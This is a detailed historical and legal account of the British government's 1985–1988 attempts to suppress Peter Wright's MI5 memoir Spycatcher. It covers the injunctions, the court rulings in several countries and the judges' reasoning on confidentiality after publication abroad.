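# The Spycatcher affair and the suppression of information already published abroad

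## The memoir, the court cases and how the book came out abroad

The Spycatcher affair was the British government's attempt, between 1985 and 1988, to stop the publication of *Spycatcher*, the memoir of Peter Wright, a retired officer of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. The government went to court in Australia, England, Hong Kong and New Zealand. It brought no case in the United States, where the book came out in July 1987 and immediately became a bestseller. Court orders continued to bar English newspapers from printing its contents until October 1988, even though people in London could order the book by post from New York.

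An injunction is a court order that forbids someone to do something, in this case to publish, and a court can punish anyone who breaks it. An interlocutory injunction is a temporary one that lasts until the full trial decides the case. The government based its claims for temporary and permanent injunctions on the duty of confidence, which is the legal duty not to disclose information received in confidence. This duty can also bind third parties, such as newspapers, who know where the information came from. The Attorney General, the government's chief law officer, sued under this civil duty rather than the Official Secrets Acts. Wright lived in Tasmania, out of reach of the English courts, so the English cases were all against newspapers.

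### Wright and his allegations

Wright joined MI5 in September 1955 as a scientific adviser in its counter-espionage branch. He resigned in January 1976, after three years as a consultant on the Director-General's personal staff, and left for Australia with a grievance about his pension. According to *The Spycatcher Saga* (Williams, 1989), a representative of the publisher Heinemann approached him in March 1985 for a candid account of his career.

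The European Court of Human Rights (the Strasbourg Court) gave the most detailed chronology of what followed in *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), the ruling that closed the affair. In the book, Wright described MI5's organisation, methods and staff, and accused the service of extensive lawbreaking. He alleged that MI5 had burgled and bugged the embassies of allied as well as hostile countries, and that some of its officers had plotted against the Labour prime minister Harold Wilson. He also described a plan to assassinate President Nasser of Egypt. His best-known charge was that Sir Roger Hollis, the head of MI5 from 1956 to 1965, had been a Soviet agent.

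Successive governments denied the two most serious of these allegations. Margaret Thatcher, then prime minister, told the House of Commons in 1981 that a review by a former Cabinet Secretary, Lord Trend, had agreed with those who concluded that Hollis had not been a spy, though nobody could prove it. In May 1987 she reported that MI5's Director-General had found no evidence of a plot against Wilson. Wright thought such internal inquiries inadequate. In 1984 he gave a 150-page dossier on Hollis to a Member of Parliament, hoping for publicity in the Commons, but the MP passed it to the government.

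Little of this was new by the time Wright wrote his book. Mr Justice Scott, who tried the English case in late 1987, reviewed the earlier disclosures in a judgment printed with the House of Lords' *A.-G. v. Guardian Newspapers (No. 2)* (1990). The two sides had agreed a list of twelve books and three television programmes, and Scott found most of Wright's allegations in them, including, he thought, all the more obviously important ones. Two of the books, *Their Trade is Treachery* (1981) and *Too Secret Too Long* (1984), were by the journalist Chapman Pincher, and Wright had been one of his sources. Wright had also given Granada Television a long interview, broadcast on 16 July 1984, in which he argued the case against Hollis, named several past and present officers, and described a 1955 MI5 burglary that, as far as Scott knew, nobody had made public before. Granada showed the programme again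 in December 1986, while the British government was suing Wright in Sydney.

The government had taken no action over most of this. It had the manuscript of *Their Trade is Treachery* about six weeks before publication, from an intermediary who said he could get the publisher to drop the book, and it did nothing. Officials later explained that legal action would have compromised the intermediary, and that they could not tell which insider had talked to Pincher. Scott called these reasons "shallow and unconvincing". MI5 knew of the Granada interview by May 1984 at the latest, and one of the producers testified that the service had refused to let a former officer appear and answer Wright. Yet the government did act against *A Matter of Trust*, a history of MI5 by Nigel West. It obtained an injunction in October 1982 and allowed publication once West had agreed to cuts. The government's lawyers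 said *Spycatcher* was different because its author's years inside the service gave old allegations an authority they had lacked.

### The English injunctions

The government sued first in Australia, where Heinemann meant to publish. The Attorney General began proceedings in the Supreme Court of New South Wales in September 1985, and on 17 September Wright and his publisher promised the court not to publish before it had heard the claim, a promise they kept. Throughout the Australian case the government objected to the book as a whole and declined to say which passages would harm national security.

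The dispute reached England on 22 and 23 June 1986, when the *Observer* and the *Guardian*, both of which had been campaigning for an inquiry into MI5, published short articles reporting on the coming hearing in Australia and outlining some of Wright's allegations. Scott later inferred that the journalists got their information from someone at the publisher or its solicitors. Within days the Attorney General obtained a temporary order against both papers, and on 11 July Mr Justice Millett continued it in a modified form. The Millett injunctions barred the two papers from publishing anything Wright had learned as an MI5 officer, or attributing to him any information about the service. They could still quote what Pincher's books and the Granada programme had already attributed to Wright, and report what came out in Parliament or in open court.

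At first these orders bound only two newspapers. On 27 April 1987 a third, the *Independent*, filled nearly all of its front page with a summary of the manuscript, having received an unsolicited copy. Two London evening papers followed the same day, and within a week similar reports had appeared in Melbourne, Canberra and Washington. The Attorney General asked the court to punish the three English papers for contempt of court, which means conduct that interferes with justice and includes knowingly defeating the purpose of an injunction against someone else. In June a judge ruled that the reports could not be contempt because the injunctions did not name these papers. On 15 July the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling, and from then on the Millett injunctions in effect bound the whole British press.

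By that date the book was out. Viking Penguin, the American subsidiary of an English publisher, had bought the United States rights and announced its edition on 14 May. Andrew Neil, the editor of the *Sunday Times*, then bought the British serial rights from Heinemann and planned his first extract to coincide with the American launch. Heinemann could not send him the manuscript without breaking its promise to the Australian court, so Neil flew to the United States on 7 July and got a copy from Viking Penguin. On Sunday 12 July the paper left the extract out of its first edition, about 76,000 copies, so that the government would not notice until it was too late to stop the presses. The later editions, about 1.25 million copies, carried it. The Attorney General began contempt proceedings the next day.

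Viking Penguin published *Spycatcher* on 14 July 1987, though some shops had put copies on sale a day early. The *Observer* and the *Guardian* asked the court to lift the injunctions, and a judge did so on 22 July. Two days later the Court of Appeal replaced them with a narrower order, and on 30 July the judges of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, voted by three to two to keep the ban until the trial. The newspapers defeated the claim for a permanent ban at that trial, in December 1987, and again in the Court of Appeal in February 1988, but each time the judges imposed new temporary orders while the government appealed. The ban ended on 13 October 1988, when the House of Lords gave its final judgment and "discharged all the injunctions", as the Attorney General later summarised it for Parliament (Hansard, 1991). The contempt cases continued. In May 1989 a judge fined the *Independent*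 and the *Sunday Times* £50,000 each; the Court of Appeal upheld the findings of contempt in 1990 but cancelled the fines.

### Why Britain could not stop the book at its source

The trial in Sydney opened in November 1986. The government's chief witness was Sir Robert Armstrong, the Cabinet Secretary and the prime minister's most senior official. Malcolm Turnbull, Heinemann's young solicitor and a future prime minister of Australia, cross-examined him about a letter Armstrong had written to Pincher's publisher in 1981, asking for a copy of *Their Trade is Treachery* when the government already had one. Armstrong conceded that the letter had been "economical with the truth", a phrase now better remembered than most of the case. His position was also weak because, as Scott established a year later, he gave evidence without knowing the full facts of the 1981 decision, although others in government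 must have known them.

Britain lost at all three levels of the Australian courts, on a different ground each time. Mr Justice Powell, who gave judgment on 13 March 1987, decided the case on its facts. He held that much of the information in the book was no longer confidential and that publishing the rest would not harm the British government or MI5. An appendix to his judgment listed 33 books on security and intelligence that the parties had put in evidence. As Williams notes, Powell also stressed that Britain had to some extent acquiesced in the earlier disclosures, so its inaction over Pincher and Granada weakened its case.

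The New South Wales Court of Appeal dismissed Britain's appeal on 24 September 1987 by two votes to one. Both judges in the majority thought the claim was not one for an Australian court to decide, but they gave different reasons. A 1990 *Malaya Law Review* article, also called *The Spycatcher Saga*, compares them. Justice Kirby relied on an old rule that the courts of one country do not enforce the penal or other public laws of another. He thought Britain was using a claim of confidence to enforce its own official secrecy law in Australia. Justice McHugh reasoned that Britain could win only by showing that disclosure would damage the British public interest, and that Australian courts would regularly cause diplomatic embarrassment if they ruled on the public interest of a foreign country. Chief Justice Street dissented. He accepted that a foreign government could not ordinarily bring such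 a claim, but thought the court could hear this one because the Australian government supported it.

The Australian case ended in the High Court. On 29 September 1987 one of its judges refused a temporary injunction, and Heinemann published in Australia on 13 October, three months after the American edition. (These dates are the Strasbourg Court's; some accounts say the Australian edition came first.) On 2 June 1988 the full High Court unanimously dismissed Britain's appeal. Six of the seven judges held that Australian courts could not enforce a foreign state's governmental interests, whatever legal form the state gave its claim. In substance, they found, Britain was trying to keep British intelligence operations secret. They also rejected Street's solution because they thought access to the courts should not depend on a decision of the executive. Parliament would have to legislate to give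 friendly states a remedy.

Britain might well have won on Powell's reasoning if the book had contained real and fresh secrets, but on the High Court's it would have lost however secret the contents were. Lord Keith, one of the English Law Lords, drew that conclusion about the High Court's ruling with some alarm in 1988, and suggested that allied nations consider an international agreement on the point. The lawyer F.A. Mann thought the High Court was wrong because Wright owed the same duty of confidence as any employee, and it was incidental that his employer was the Crown. *The Spycatcher Saga* in the *Malaya Law Review* takes much the same view. The objection has some force, because a private company could presumably have sued a former employee in Sydney on this basis. But Britain's case depended on harm to national security, and it is hard to see how a court could weigh that harm while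 treating the plaintiff as just another employer.

New Zealand's judges showed that the book could still have come out if the law had been more favourable to Britain. The British government sued the publisher of *The Dominion*, a Wellington newspaper that had printed extracts. The trial judge refused an injunction on 15 December 1987, and the New Zealand Court of Appeal (1988) also ruled against Britain on 15 March. Its president, Sir Robin Cooke, disagreed with the Australians on principle. He thought that in a shrinking world courts should do what they could to protect the security of a friendly state, provided their own government supported the claim. But he held that the public interest that counted was New Zealand's, and that it favoured letting New Zealanders read the material. When Britain sought leave to take the case to the Privy Council in London, Cooke stressed again, in the Court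 of Appeal's *Attorney-General for the United Kingdom v Wellington Newspapers Ltd (No 2)* (1988), that the merits had to be assessed from a New Zealand court's point of view.

The government succeeded only in Hong Kong, then a British colony. On 1 August 1987, a judge there stopped the *South China Morning Post* from printing extracts. A second judge lifted the order on 24 August, but the Hong Kong Court of Appeal (1987) allowed the Attorney General's appeal.

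None of this could have kept the book off the market once an American publisher had it. The Attorney General's advisers said that a suit in the United States had no prospect of success, and expert evidence at the English trial supported them. Because the First Amendment guarantees freedom of speech, the government could not expect an American court to stop a publication in advance (a "prior restraint"). The government's solicitor wrote to Viking Penguin's English parent company, hoping that it would stop its subsidiary from publishing, but it did not. Britain took no legal action in the United States or Canada.

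### Copies coming back into Britain

Copies of the book began to reach Britain almost at once. British visitors to the United States brought them home, and people in Britain ordered them from American shops by telephone or post. The shops advertised widely in Britain, so their numbers and addresses were easy to find. The magazine *Private Eye* carried advertisements for the book every month from July to October 1987. On 14 August, Danish radio read out about ten pages in English, and listeners in Britain could pick up the broadcast.

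The number of copies imported is uncertain. Two booksellers alone, one in New York and one in Los Angeles, had sent about 1,200 to England by the end of October. Scott put the total at several thousand at least. In August, Heinemann's British company had given the *Observer* a far higher estimate of about 10,000 a week, but a publisher has reason to exaggerate demand, and Scott did not adopt the figure.

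The government had statutory power to ban imports of the book but never used it. According to the Strasbourg Court, it thought a ban would probably be ineffective. That is plausible, since travellers could easily carry a copy, but nobody tested it. Neither the post office nor customs tried to intercept copies, so private buyers could still import the book. Scott, in the House of Lords report, called the omission "puzzling", because the same government was working hard to close every other channel. It sent warning letters to British booksellers and acted to keep the book out of public libraries. In October 1987 a judge ruled that a library which acquired *Spycatcher* for its readers before the trial would be interfering with the administration of justice.

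### Print runs and the effect of the ban on sales

By the end of October 1987 Viking Penguin had printed about 715,000 copies in the United States and sold nearly all of them. The Canadian publisher had printed about 100,000. Heinemann printed 145,000 for Australia, where about half sold within a month or so, and 30,000 in Ireland, close to Britain, where the book was banned. These printings came to roughly 990,000 copies in four countries, not including translations or the nearly 100,000 copies sent to continental Europe. Wright had sold translation rights in twelve languages. *Spycatcher* was on the *New York Times* bestseller list from 2 August to 25 October, including nine weeks at number one.

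Many people concluded that the book sold so well because of the ban. Turnbull said in 2011 that Thatcher's "iron will" had made it a global bestseller, though as the publisher's former counsel he was not a neutral observer. The timing supports his view. Newspapers in Britain and elsewhere reported the Sydney trial in detail at the end of 1986, months before Viking Penguin announced its edition, so American readers first knew the book as the one the British government was trying to suppress. The memoir's content alone also does not easily explain such large sales, since its main charges had been in print since 1981.

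Still, all of this evidence is circumstantial. No one can observe how *Spycatcher* would have sold without the ban, and there is no good comparison. Pincher's books made the same charges without a court fight, but he was a journalist, and a senior MI5 officer's memoir would probably have found many readers anyway. The *Sunday Times* sold only slightly more copies than usual on the day of its extract, but this is weak evidence that demand was modest, because Neil had kept the extract secret and few buyers can have known it was coming. The ban's effect may also have differed between countries. It gave the book free publicity in both the United States and Britain, but in Britain it also kept the book out of the shops for more than a year, and some people who would have bought it there surely never ordered it from New York.

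## The case for keeping the ban after publication abroad

The government objected to a former MI5 officer publishing his memoirs at all, and never based its case on a particular secret in *Spycatcher*. It could therefore still argue for the ban after the book was published in the United States.

### Armstrong's evidence

The evidence came from two affidavits (sworn written statements) that Sir Robert Armstrong had made in September 1985 for the Australian case. The House of Lords judgments in *Attorney General v Guardian Newspapers Ltd (No.1)* (1987) quote them at length. Armstrong said that any narrative based on what Wright had learned as a senior officer would cause damage that nobody could quantify. He also said that friendly foreign services would lose confidence in MI5's ability to protect classified information, that other people and organisations would become less willing to help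 it, and that other officers with similar knowledge might try to publish too.

Armstrong also explained why the government would not identify the harmful passages. He argued that the Attorney General would have to disclose more confidential material to say what damage a disclosure would do. He also argued that no one could safely assume a dull fact was harmless, because a hostile service might combine it with other facts and use it to check whether its own sources were reliable. This is a good reason for a flat rule against unauthorised memoirs, but it is very hard for a court to test because the government would never have to show that anything in the book was dangerous.

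### Millett's order of July 1986

Mr Justice Millett had to decide what the *Observer* and the *Guardian* could print before the trial. English judges usually decided applications for temporary bans by a test from a 1975 patent case, *American Cyanamid v Ethicon*. Without trying to settle the dispute, the judge asks whether the claimant has a real prospect of winning and whether money could later compensate for the losses either side suffered before trial. If money would not be enough, he asks whether granting or refusing the ban would cause less harm.

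Both sides accepted that damages would be useless to the government. Millett recognised a public interest both in keeping the material confidential and in publishing it. He held that before trial the court should favour restraint, unless the newspapers had a serious public-interest defence that might succeed. His main reason was that wrongly refusing the order would do more harm than wrongly granting it. If he refused, the newspapers could publish at once and the Attorney General would have nothing left to win at trial. An order would only delay publication if the newspapers later won, and the events in question were already many years old. He found Armstrong's evidence credible, although nobody had yet cross-examined Armstrong on it.

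Millett limited this reasoning in a way that became important later. He let the two papers report whatever came out in open court in Australia, and whatever the Australian courts left people free to publish after the trial. He saw no reason to deny them information that "every other newspaper in the world" would be free to print. The European Court of Human Rights recorded that every appeal judge who dealt with the temporary injunctions thought he had been right to grant them in 1986. Those judges included the two Law Lords who voted to lift them a year later.

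### How an order against two newspapers bound the rest

The injunctions named only the *Observer* and the *Guardian*, and they would have achieved little if every other paper could print the same material. The Court of Appeal addressed this problem in its ruling of 15 July 1987 in the *Independent* case. It reasoned that Millett's order was meant to keep the material confidential until the trial. A newspaper that published the material would destroy the confidentiality at issue in the trial, and the court held that this would interfere with the administration of justice even if the order did not name that newspaper. A court could convict a newspaper of contempt only if it found that the newspaper had specifically intended to interfere.

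In these proceedings the Attorney General acted as guardian of the administration of justice, not as the government's representative, as he did in the confidence claim. The distinction mattered in law, but in practice an order made after hearing two newspapers now restrained editors whose papers had taken no part in the hearing. Those papers could ask the court to vary the order, though the three in the *Independent* case did not. The ruling also had geographical limits. Lord Oliver, one of the five Law Lords who heard the July appeal, remarked that at the time of the hearing people could still publish the allegations in Scotland, Northern Ireland and the Channel Islands.

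The principle still held after the ban ended. The *Sunday Times* had escaped its fine but still appealed against the finding of contempt. The House of Lords dismissed that appeal on 11 April 1991, two and a half years after anyone in Britain became free to print the book's contents.

### The case after the American edition

Once *Spycatcher* was on sale in America, the government could no longer argue that an injunction would keep the book's contents from a foreign power. It produced no new evidence of the remaining harm, so its counsel, John Mummery, had to rely on Armstrong's affidavits of 1985. He argued instead that the ban would discourage other officers from copying Wright, show allies that Britain still enforced secrecy, and close the British market to unauthorised memoirs. He said it would also stop newspapers and publishers from defeating a court order by arranging for a book to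 appear elsewhere.

Sir Nicolas Browne-Wilkinson, the Vice-Chancellor, was the first judge to consider the case for keeping the ban. He rejected it, lifting the injunctions on 22 July 1987 with "considerable hesitation". He accepted that discouraging future memoirs was "a real point", and thought that Britain was probably the best market for them. But he gave more weight to the freedom of the press and to the harm the courts would do to their own reputation by making orders that could not work.

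Two days later the Court of Appeal issued a new order as a compromise. It barred the press from publishing extracts from the book or statements by Wright on security matters, but allowed "a summary in very general terms" of his allegations. The three judges gave different reasons for keeping some restraint. Sir John Donaldson wanted to restore confidence in MI5 by showing that its officers could not publish without permission. Lord Justice Ralph Gibson wanted to protect the Attorney General's rights until the trial, and Lord Justice Russell thought the courts had a duty to deter the spread of material written in breach of confidence.

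Neither side defended this compromise in the House of Lords. The government wanted to suppress the substance of what Wright said, and a summary would reveal much of it. The newspapers wanted to discuss the allegations in detail, and no editor could have known how general a summary had to be to be allowed. Ralph Gibson had said that he would have lifted the injunctions if he had to choose between the original ones and none, which was the choice the Law Lords faced.

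### The House of Lords majority, 30 July 1987

Lords Brandon, Templeman and Ackner voted to keep the injunctions, and Lords Bridge and Oliver voted to lift them. They published their reasons two weeks later. The three in the majority agreed with one another but made slightly different arguments.

Brandon's opinion was the most cautious. He accepted that most of the damage Armstrong had predicted had already happened and that no court could undo it. But he thought there was still a risk that others would imitate Wright, and that a judge could not measure it by instinct. He thought someone like Armstrong should give evidence about it at a trial and face cross-examination. He repeated Millett's point that lifting the order before then would destroy the Attorney General's case for good, while keeping it would only delay the newspapers. He declined to predict who would win.

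Brandon also rejected the claim that everyone already knew what was in the book. People who badly wanted a copy could get one, but that did not put its contents "within the knowledge of the public as a whole". If it had, he asked, why were the newspapers so keen to print them? And if publication in America had ended the newspapers' duty of confidence, it had apparently ended Wright's too, so Wright could come home and publish in London. Brandon was not willing to reach that result after three days of incomplete argument.

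Templeman was less tentative and gave three reasons for keeping the ban. First, serving officers could not answer an accusation without revealing more secrets. He said they would be largely free from harassment while there were only "odd copies" of the book in the country, but not if a newspaper serialised it. Second, lifting the ban would set a precedent that let Wright send a new allegation to the *Washington Post*, wait for it to appear, and then see it printed all over the British press. Third, newspapers had published in defiance of the purpose of Millett's order, and he thought that lifting it now would reward them. He held that these reasons met the test in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires a restriction on free expression to be "necessary in a democratic society".

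Templeman added that a worried officer could go to the police, the prime minister or the Security Commission (an official advisory body), and that journalists could investigate the allegations themselves. This was perhaps the least convincing part of his speech, because Wright had already passed his dossier to a Member of Parliament and failed to get the inquiry he wanted.

Ackner thought the case was simple. Everyone accepted that the Attorney General had an arguable claim, that damages were worthless to him and that the public interest in an efficient security service was real. Letting the newspapers publish before a trial would therefore deny him justice. Ackner thought it would also create a "Charter for Traitors", because anyone could escape the English courts by publishing first in a country whose courts would not stop them. He agreed with Mummery that English law would then have surrendered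 to the American Constitution.

The majority went further than the Attorney General had asked. They deleted Millett's exception for reports of what Australian lawyers and witnesses said in open court, because they feared that the *Sunday Times* would print long extracts read aloud in Sydney. The government later told the European Court of Human Rights that the deletion had made no practical difference to reporting. It was still striking, because the judges described their order as a way to preserve the existing position until the trial.

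The majority's strongest argument was that lifting the ban would destroy the government's claim, while keeping it would only delay publication. This was clearly right in 1986, when the book was still a manuscript. By July 1987 the argument held only if winning at trial would still have given the government something of value. Brandon thought deterrence might be enough, so the argument now depended almost entirely on deterrence.

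### The injunction in Hong Kong

The government used the same reasoning to win its only overseas victory, in Hong Kong. The *South China Morning Post* had acquired serial rights through an associated company in Australia. Mr Justice Barnett lifted the first injunction against the paper. He accepted that the Attorney General had an arguable case and some legitimate interest to protect in Hong Kong, but he could not see what permanent damage publication before a trial would cause.

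On 8 September the Hong Kong Court of Appeal (1987) restored the ban by two votes to one. Mr Justice Hunter, in the majority, relied heavily on the speeches in London. He denied that the case threatened free speech and said the court had to "hold the ring" between two public interests until a trial. Mr Justice Jones thought Millett's order had been "wholly justified" in its time, but pointed out that the book's contents had since become public knowledge.

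The decision adds little independent support for the ban, because the majority were following the House of Lords and the deterrence argument was weaker in Hong Kong than in London. The Attorney General's counsel had accepted before Barnett that the point about denying Wright his best market did not apply there. The case was also politically damaging. A Foreign Office note from that September reported local comment that Britain was stifling free speech, with implications for individual freedoms after the handover to China in 1997. The official reply was that the case concerned an officer's duty of confidence and had nothing to do with free speech.

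### Whether gagging newspapers deters officers

Lord Oliver said that Mummery had almost persuaded him, but he dissented, largely because the ban now served to punish Wright and deter other officers. The *Observer* and the *Guardian* had not helped Wright to publish, and Oliver doubted that a court could properly restrain them simply for those purposes. He also doubted that the ban would work as a deterrent, because an officer who wanted to publish could still go to America, whatever the English courts did to English newspapers. If anything deterred him, it would be the government's long pursuit of Wright and the prospect of an account of profits, an order to hand over the money made from a wrong.

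The best reply is that the government had very little power over the author. Wright was in Tasmania, and a judge in Sydney had already ruled for him. Ackner pointed out that no one knew whether an Australian or Canadian court would order an account of profits, and that an author might have spent the money by then. Some authors would not care about money and might write from spite or to further a campaign. Lord Griffiths later gave the example of a Mr Cavendish, who had published a private memoir at his own expense. The English courts could still deny such a person a large audience at home, which was probably the audience that mattered most to Wright, who wanted a British inquiry. Oliver conceded this and said it explained why the government wanted the injunction, but he replied that it could justify one against these newspapers only if they were themselves about to violate one of the government's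 rights.

Brandon had wanted evidence on the question. Armstrong gave it at the trial in late 1987, but it did not help the government much. Mr Justice Scott, whose assessment Griffiths quoted in the House of Lords in 1988, noted that an officer who stayed in England could not publish anyway, and that one who left already had Wright's example as "a lamentable beacon". Scott gave some weight to the risk that journalists would press other officers to respond to the book. He believed Armstrong's report that people who had helped MI5 were now anxious about exposure, but Armstrong did not suggest that an injunction would make them feel safer. Scott thought it "somewhat unreal" to suppose that granting or refusing an injunction would make any difference to allies. Armstrong's evidence about morale was his own opinion of how officers would react, not a report of what they had said.

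Sales abroad also weakened the argument that losing the British market would deter future authors. The book had become a bestseller in America while English newspapers were under injunction, so a future author could reasonably conclude that he did not need British sales. A ban might still have deterred an officer with a less famous story, or one who cared more about opinion at home. The government produced no evidence of such an officer, though it is hard to imagine what evidence it could have produced.

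Griffiths offered a narrower and more persuasive version of the argument in 1988. He agreed that the *Observer* and the *Guardian* should be free to publish, and he thought it unrealistic to claim that further publication would hurt MI5's morale. But he would have stopped the *Sunday Times* from continuing its serial. In June 1987 its editor had agreed to pay £150,000 for the British rights, including £25,000 towards the Australian publisher's legal expenses. Most of the money, £125,000, was due only if the paper serialised the book within a month of its first publication anywhere in the world. Griffiths thought the paper had therefore encouraged the foreign publication that did the real damage. He argued that the courts should make such deals unprofitable, and that it was "unseemly" to let the paper continue the serial as long as it handed over its profits.

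This version largely meets Oliver's objection, because it restrains a paper that had taken part in Wright's venture and leaves the others alone. The contract is also the best evidence in the case that money from the British market could encourage publication abroad. Griffiths added that readers would lose nothing, because they could read other newspapers. The other four Law Lords disagreed. Lord Brightman, who had at first leaned towards Griffiths's view, could not see how it served the public interest to forbid one newspaper to reprint what all its rivals were free to print. Such a ban would still have cost the *Sunday Times* money and warned other editors against similar deals, but it would not have kept Wright's story from the British public.

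## The case that the ban had lost its purpose, and what the courts decided

From July 1987 the newspapers argued that the injunctions no longer protected anything, because courts enforce a duty of confidence to keep information secret and the contents of *Spycatcher* were no longer secret. The newspapers did not deny that Wright had broken his duty, and most of the judges who agreed with them thought his conduct disgraceful. The judges who accepted this argument did so for different reasons, and those reasons determine how far the case applies to other secrets.

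### The opinions of July 1987

Sir Nicolas Browne-Wilkinson lifted the injunctions on 22 July after applying the ordinary *American Cyanamid* test. He assumed that the Attorney General still had an arguable claim, so he had to decide whether keeping or lifting the ban would do less harm. According to the European Court of Human Rights' later summary, he thought the ban's deterrent value, temporary nature and equal effect on all the media favoured keeping it. He also noted that Wright's allegations were neither new nor urgent, that Wright was still bound by his promise to the Australian court, and that lifting the ban would mean the courts were powerless to preserve a confidence. But he thought the American edition had destroyed much of the ban's purpose, and that judges should not stop the press reporting unlawful conduct by public servants unless they had to.

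According to this summary, he found the question finely balanced. His concern that unworkable orders would damage the courts' reputation could support either side. The courts would look weak if they lifted an order because Wright had found a foreign publisher, but they would also look foolish if they kept one that anybody could evade by phoning an American bookshop. The Independent reported that Lord Oliver, who heard the appeal a week later, wrote "I detect no error in his approach".

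Lord Bridge, dissenting in the House of Lords, thought the case against the injunctions was clear. He had recently chaired the Security Commission, and he said he would have supported the injunctions wholeheartedly if any of the allegations had still been undisclosed. He began by noting that the government had not tried to stop the American edition, because it knew it would fail, and had announced that it would not try to stop imports. Anyone in Britain could therefore order the book, and some traders were already selling copies by the roadside.

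Bridge also answered the majority's main argument, that lifting the ban would destroy the government's claim while keeping it would only delay the newspapers. The government's counsel had accepted that the case for the ban would be no stronger at the trial than it was already. Bridge concluded that the Law Lords should ask at once whether that case could justify a permanent ban, because a temporary one was absurd if it could not. Lord Brandon's wish to test the evidence at a trial was reasonable, but the outcome supported Bridge. Armstrong and the three editors spent most of five days in the witness box, and the government still lost in all three courts.

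For the sake of argument, Bridge assumed that the newspapers still owed the government a bare duty of conscience. He asked whether the ban protected any national security interest important enough to justify such a large restriction on free speech. Foreign intelligence services could buy the book, and the ban could not restore the confidence of allies. It could deter only an officer who was willing to go into exile and lose his profits but not to accept a smaller British readership, an idea Bridge called "rather fanciful". He said the remedy for Wright's profits was to sue for them, not to seek "a futile injunction".

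Bridge went on to compare the ban to censorship under a totalitarian regime, and predicted the government's "condemnation and humiliation" in Strasbourg. This was strong language about a temporary order, but the majority had just extended that order, without being asked, to reports of open court proceedings in Australia. But he saw much to be said for stopping the *Sunday Times* serial while leaving other papers free to discuss the allegations, if the law had allowed it.

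### Scott's judgment at the trial

By the time Mr Justice Scott heard the case in November and December 1987, the government accepted that the book's contents were no longer secret in any normal sense. It had originally sought the injunctions to keep MI5's secrets, but now wanted them to protect MI5's efficiency and reputation. Scott called this "a curious metamorphosis" in his judgment, which appears in the House of Lords report.

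The government argued that the loss of secrecy made no legal difference. It said Wright could not escape his duty by breaking it, and any newspaper that knew the information came from his breach had the same duty. Scott accepted this argument for Wright but not for the newspapers. Wright could not rely on a worldwide distribution that he had wrongly caused. The newspapers had not caused it, apart from one extract in the *Sunday Times* that Scott thought too minor to count. The press also had a legitimate role in public debate, so he had to weigh its freedom separately from Wright's.

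Scott thought both sides took too absolute a view. The *Sunday Times*'s counsel asked Armstrong why Britain could not follow the American practice, in which the CIA reads former officers' manuscripts and negotiates cuts. Armstrong replied that the published versions probably still contained information the CIA would prefer to keep private. He would not accept any public discussion of the service by an insider. Scott remarked that nobody could achieve such complete protection "this side of the Iron Curtain". But he rejected the editors' view that courts should not restrain them in advance, and thought neither the government nor the press should judge its own case.

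He found the case for press freedom overwhelming, mainly because the book was so easy to get. He acknowledged that some people did not know how to order a copy, some could not afford one, and many more, he supposed, were not interested enough to try. But he did not think a court should create a duty that kept information from most people while "the more sophisticated or better off" could read it freely. This objection is about fairness, and it would apply even if the ban had kept most people from reading the book.

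Scott also thought the alleged plot against Harold Wilson's government was a proper subject for the British public to know about. He said it would be especially objectionable if people in almost every other country could read about it but the British could not.

In February 1988 the Court of Appeal upheld his orders, although its three judges disagreed on several points. Sir John Donaldson would have stopped the *Sunday Times* from continuing its serial. Lord Justice Bingham thought the paper had done nothing wrong even when it printed its first extract.

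### The House of Lords ruling of 13 October 1988

The House of Lords upheld Scott's decision in full, with Lord Griffiths dissenting on two points. Its most important holding was that to stop a publication, the Crown must show that disclosure has damaged the public interest or is likely to. Lord Keith explained that private people can often protect a confidence without showing that disclosure would do them any real harm. An anonymous donor to charity, for example, should be able to stop someone revealing his name, even though the publicity would be flattering. The Crown must show harm to the public interest because it has no private life or feelings to hurt.

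Keith relied on two earlier cases. In one, the English courts refused to block publication of the diaries of Richard Crossman, a former cabinet minister, because revealing cabinet discussions ten years later would not inhibit current ministers. In the other, a 1980 case about leaked diplomatic papers, Mr Justice Mason of the High Court of Australia held that a government could not suppress information merely because it exposed the government to criticism.

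Keith refused the injunctions because the publication of *Spycatcher* abroad and "the ready availability of copies in this country" had already done all the possible damage. Hostile intelligence services already had whatever secrets the book contained, and he was not persuaded that publication in England would further damage morale or the trust of allies. He said he was not weighing one public interest against another or relying on the freedom of the press.

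Keith did not think publication abroad would always have this effect. The Duchess of Argyll had once won an injunction to stop a newspaper printing secrets of her marriage that her former husband had revealed. Keith thought that even if the Duke had first given them to an American paper, she could still reasonably have objected to publication in England, because it would have reached people who were more interested in her and would probably not have heard the story otherwise. He thought the same might apply if a doctor revealed an English pop group's illnesses in America. In both examples the harm depends on who reads the information, so publication at home can add to it.

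Lord Goff put more weight on the loss of confidentiality itself. He said that information is in the public domain when it is "so generally accessible" that a court cannot regard it as confidential, and that the duty of confidence generally does not apply to such information. He agreed with Scott's assessment of Armstrong's evidence but thought the evidence irrelevant. As far as he knew, breach of confidence was the only ground in English civil law for restraining information about national security, and he considered the information in this case no longer confidential. He also thought it "an absurd state of affairs" that people with imported copies could read the book while others could not get it from their local bookshop or library.

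Griffiths disagreed with Goff on this point. If he had believed that further publication would damage morale so badly that MI5 could not operate efficiently, he would have granted an injunction on national security grounds, even though the book was already public. He did not believe this, so the disagreement did not affect the result. But it shows that not all the Law Lords thought wide publication always defeats a government's claim.

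The court also decided, by four to one, that the *Observer* and the *Guardian* had not breached their duty of confidence by publishing their articles of June 1986. Keith thought it highly doubtful that linking Wright's name to the allegations had harmed the public interest. Griffiths dissented because the papers knew their information came from a breach of confidence, and could have reported the Australian case without describing the manuscript.

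All five judges held that the *Sunday Times* had broken its duty of confidence by printing its first extract on 12 July 1987, two days before the American edition appeared. The paper argued that the American edition was about to appear anyway, an argument that had persuaded Bingham in the Court of Appeal. Keith replied that on this reasoning two people who held the same secret could free each other from their duty by agreeing that both would publish. The paper had to account for its profits from the extract, and Keith said it could not deduct what it had paid for the rights. But it did not have to account for profits from any later instalments, mainly because publication abroad meant that anyone could by then print the same material.

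The Law Lords also confirmed that MI5 officers owe the Crown a lifelong duty of confidence. Griffiths thought this duty should cover even trivial facts. He allowed a possible exception for an officer who discovered serious wrongdoing and could not persuade anyone in authority to act, but found it hard to imagine such a case.

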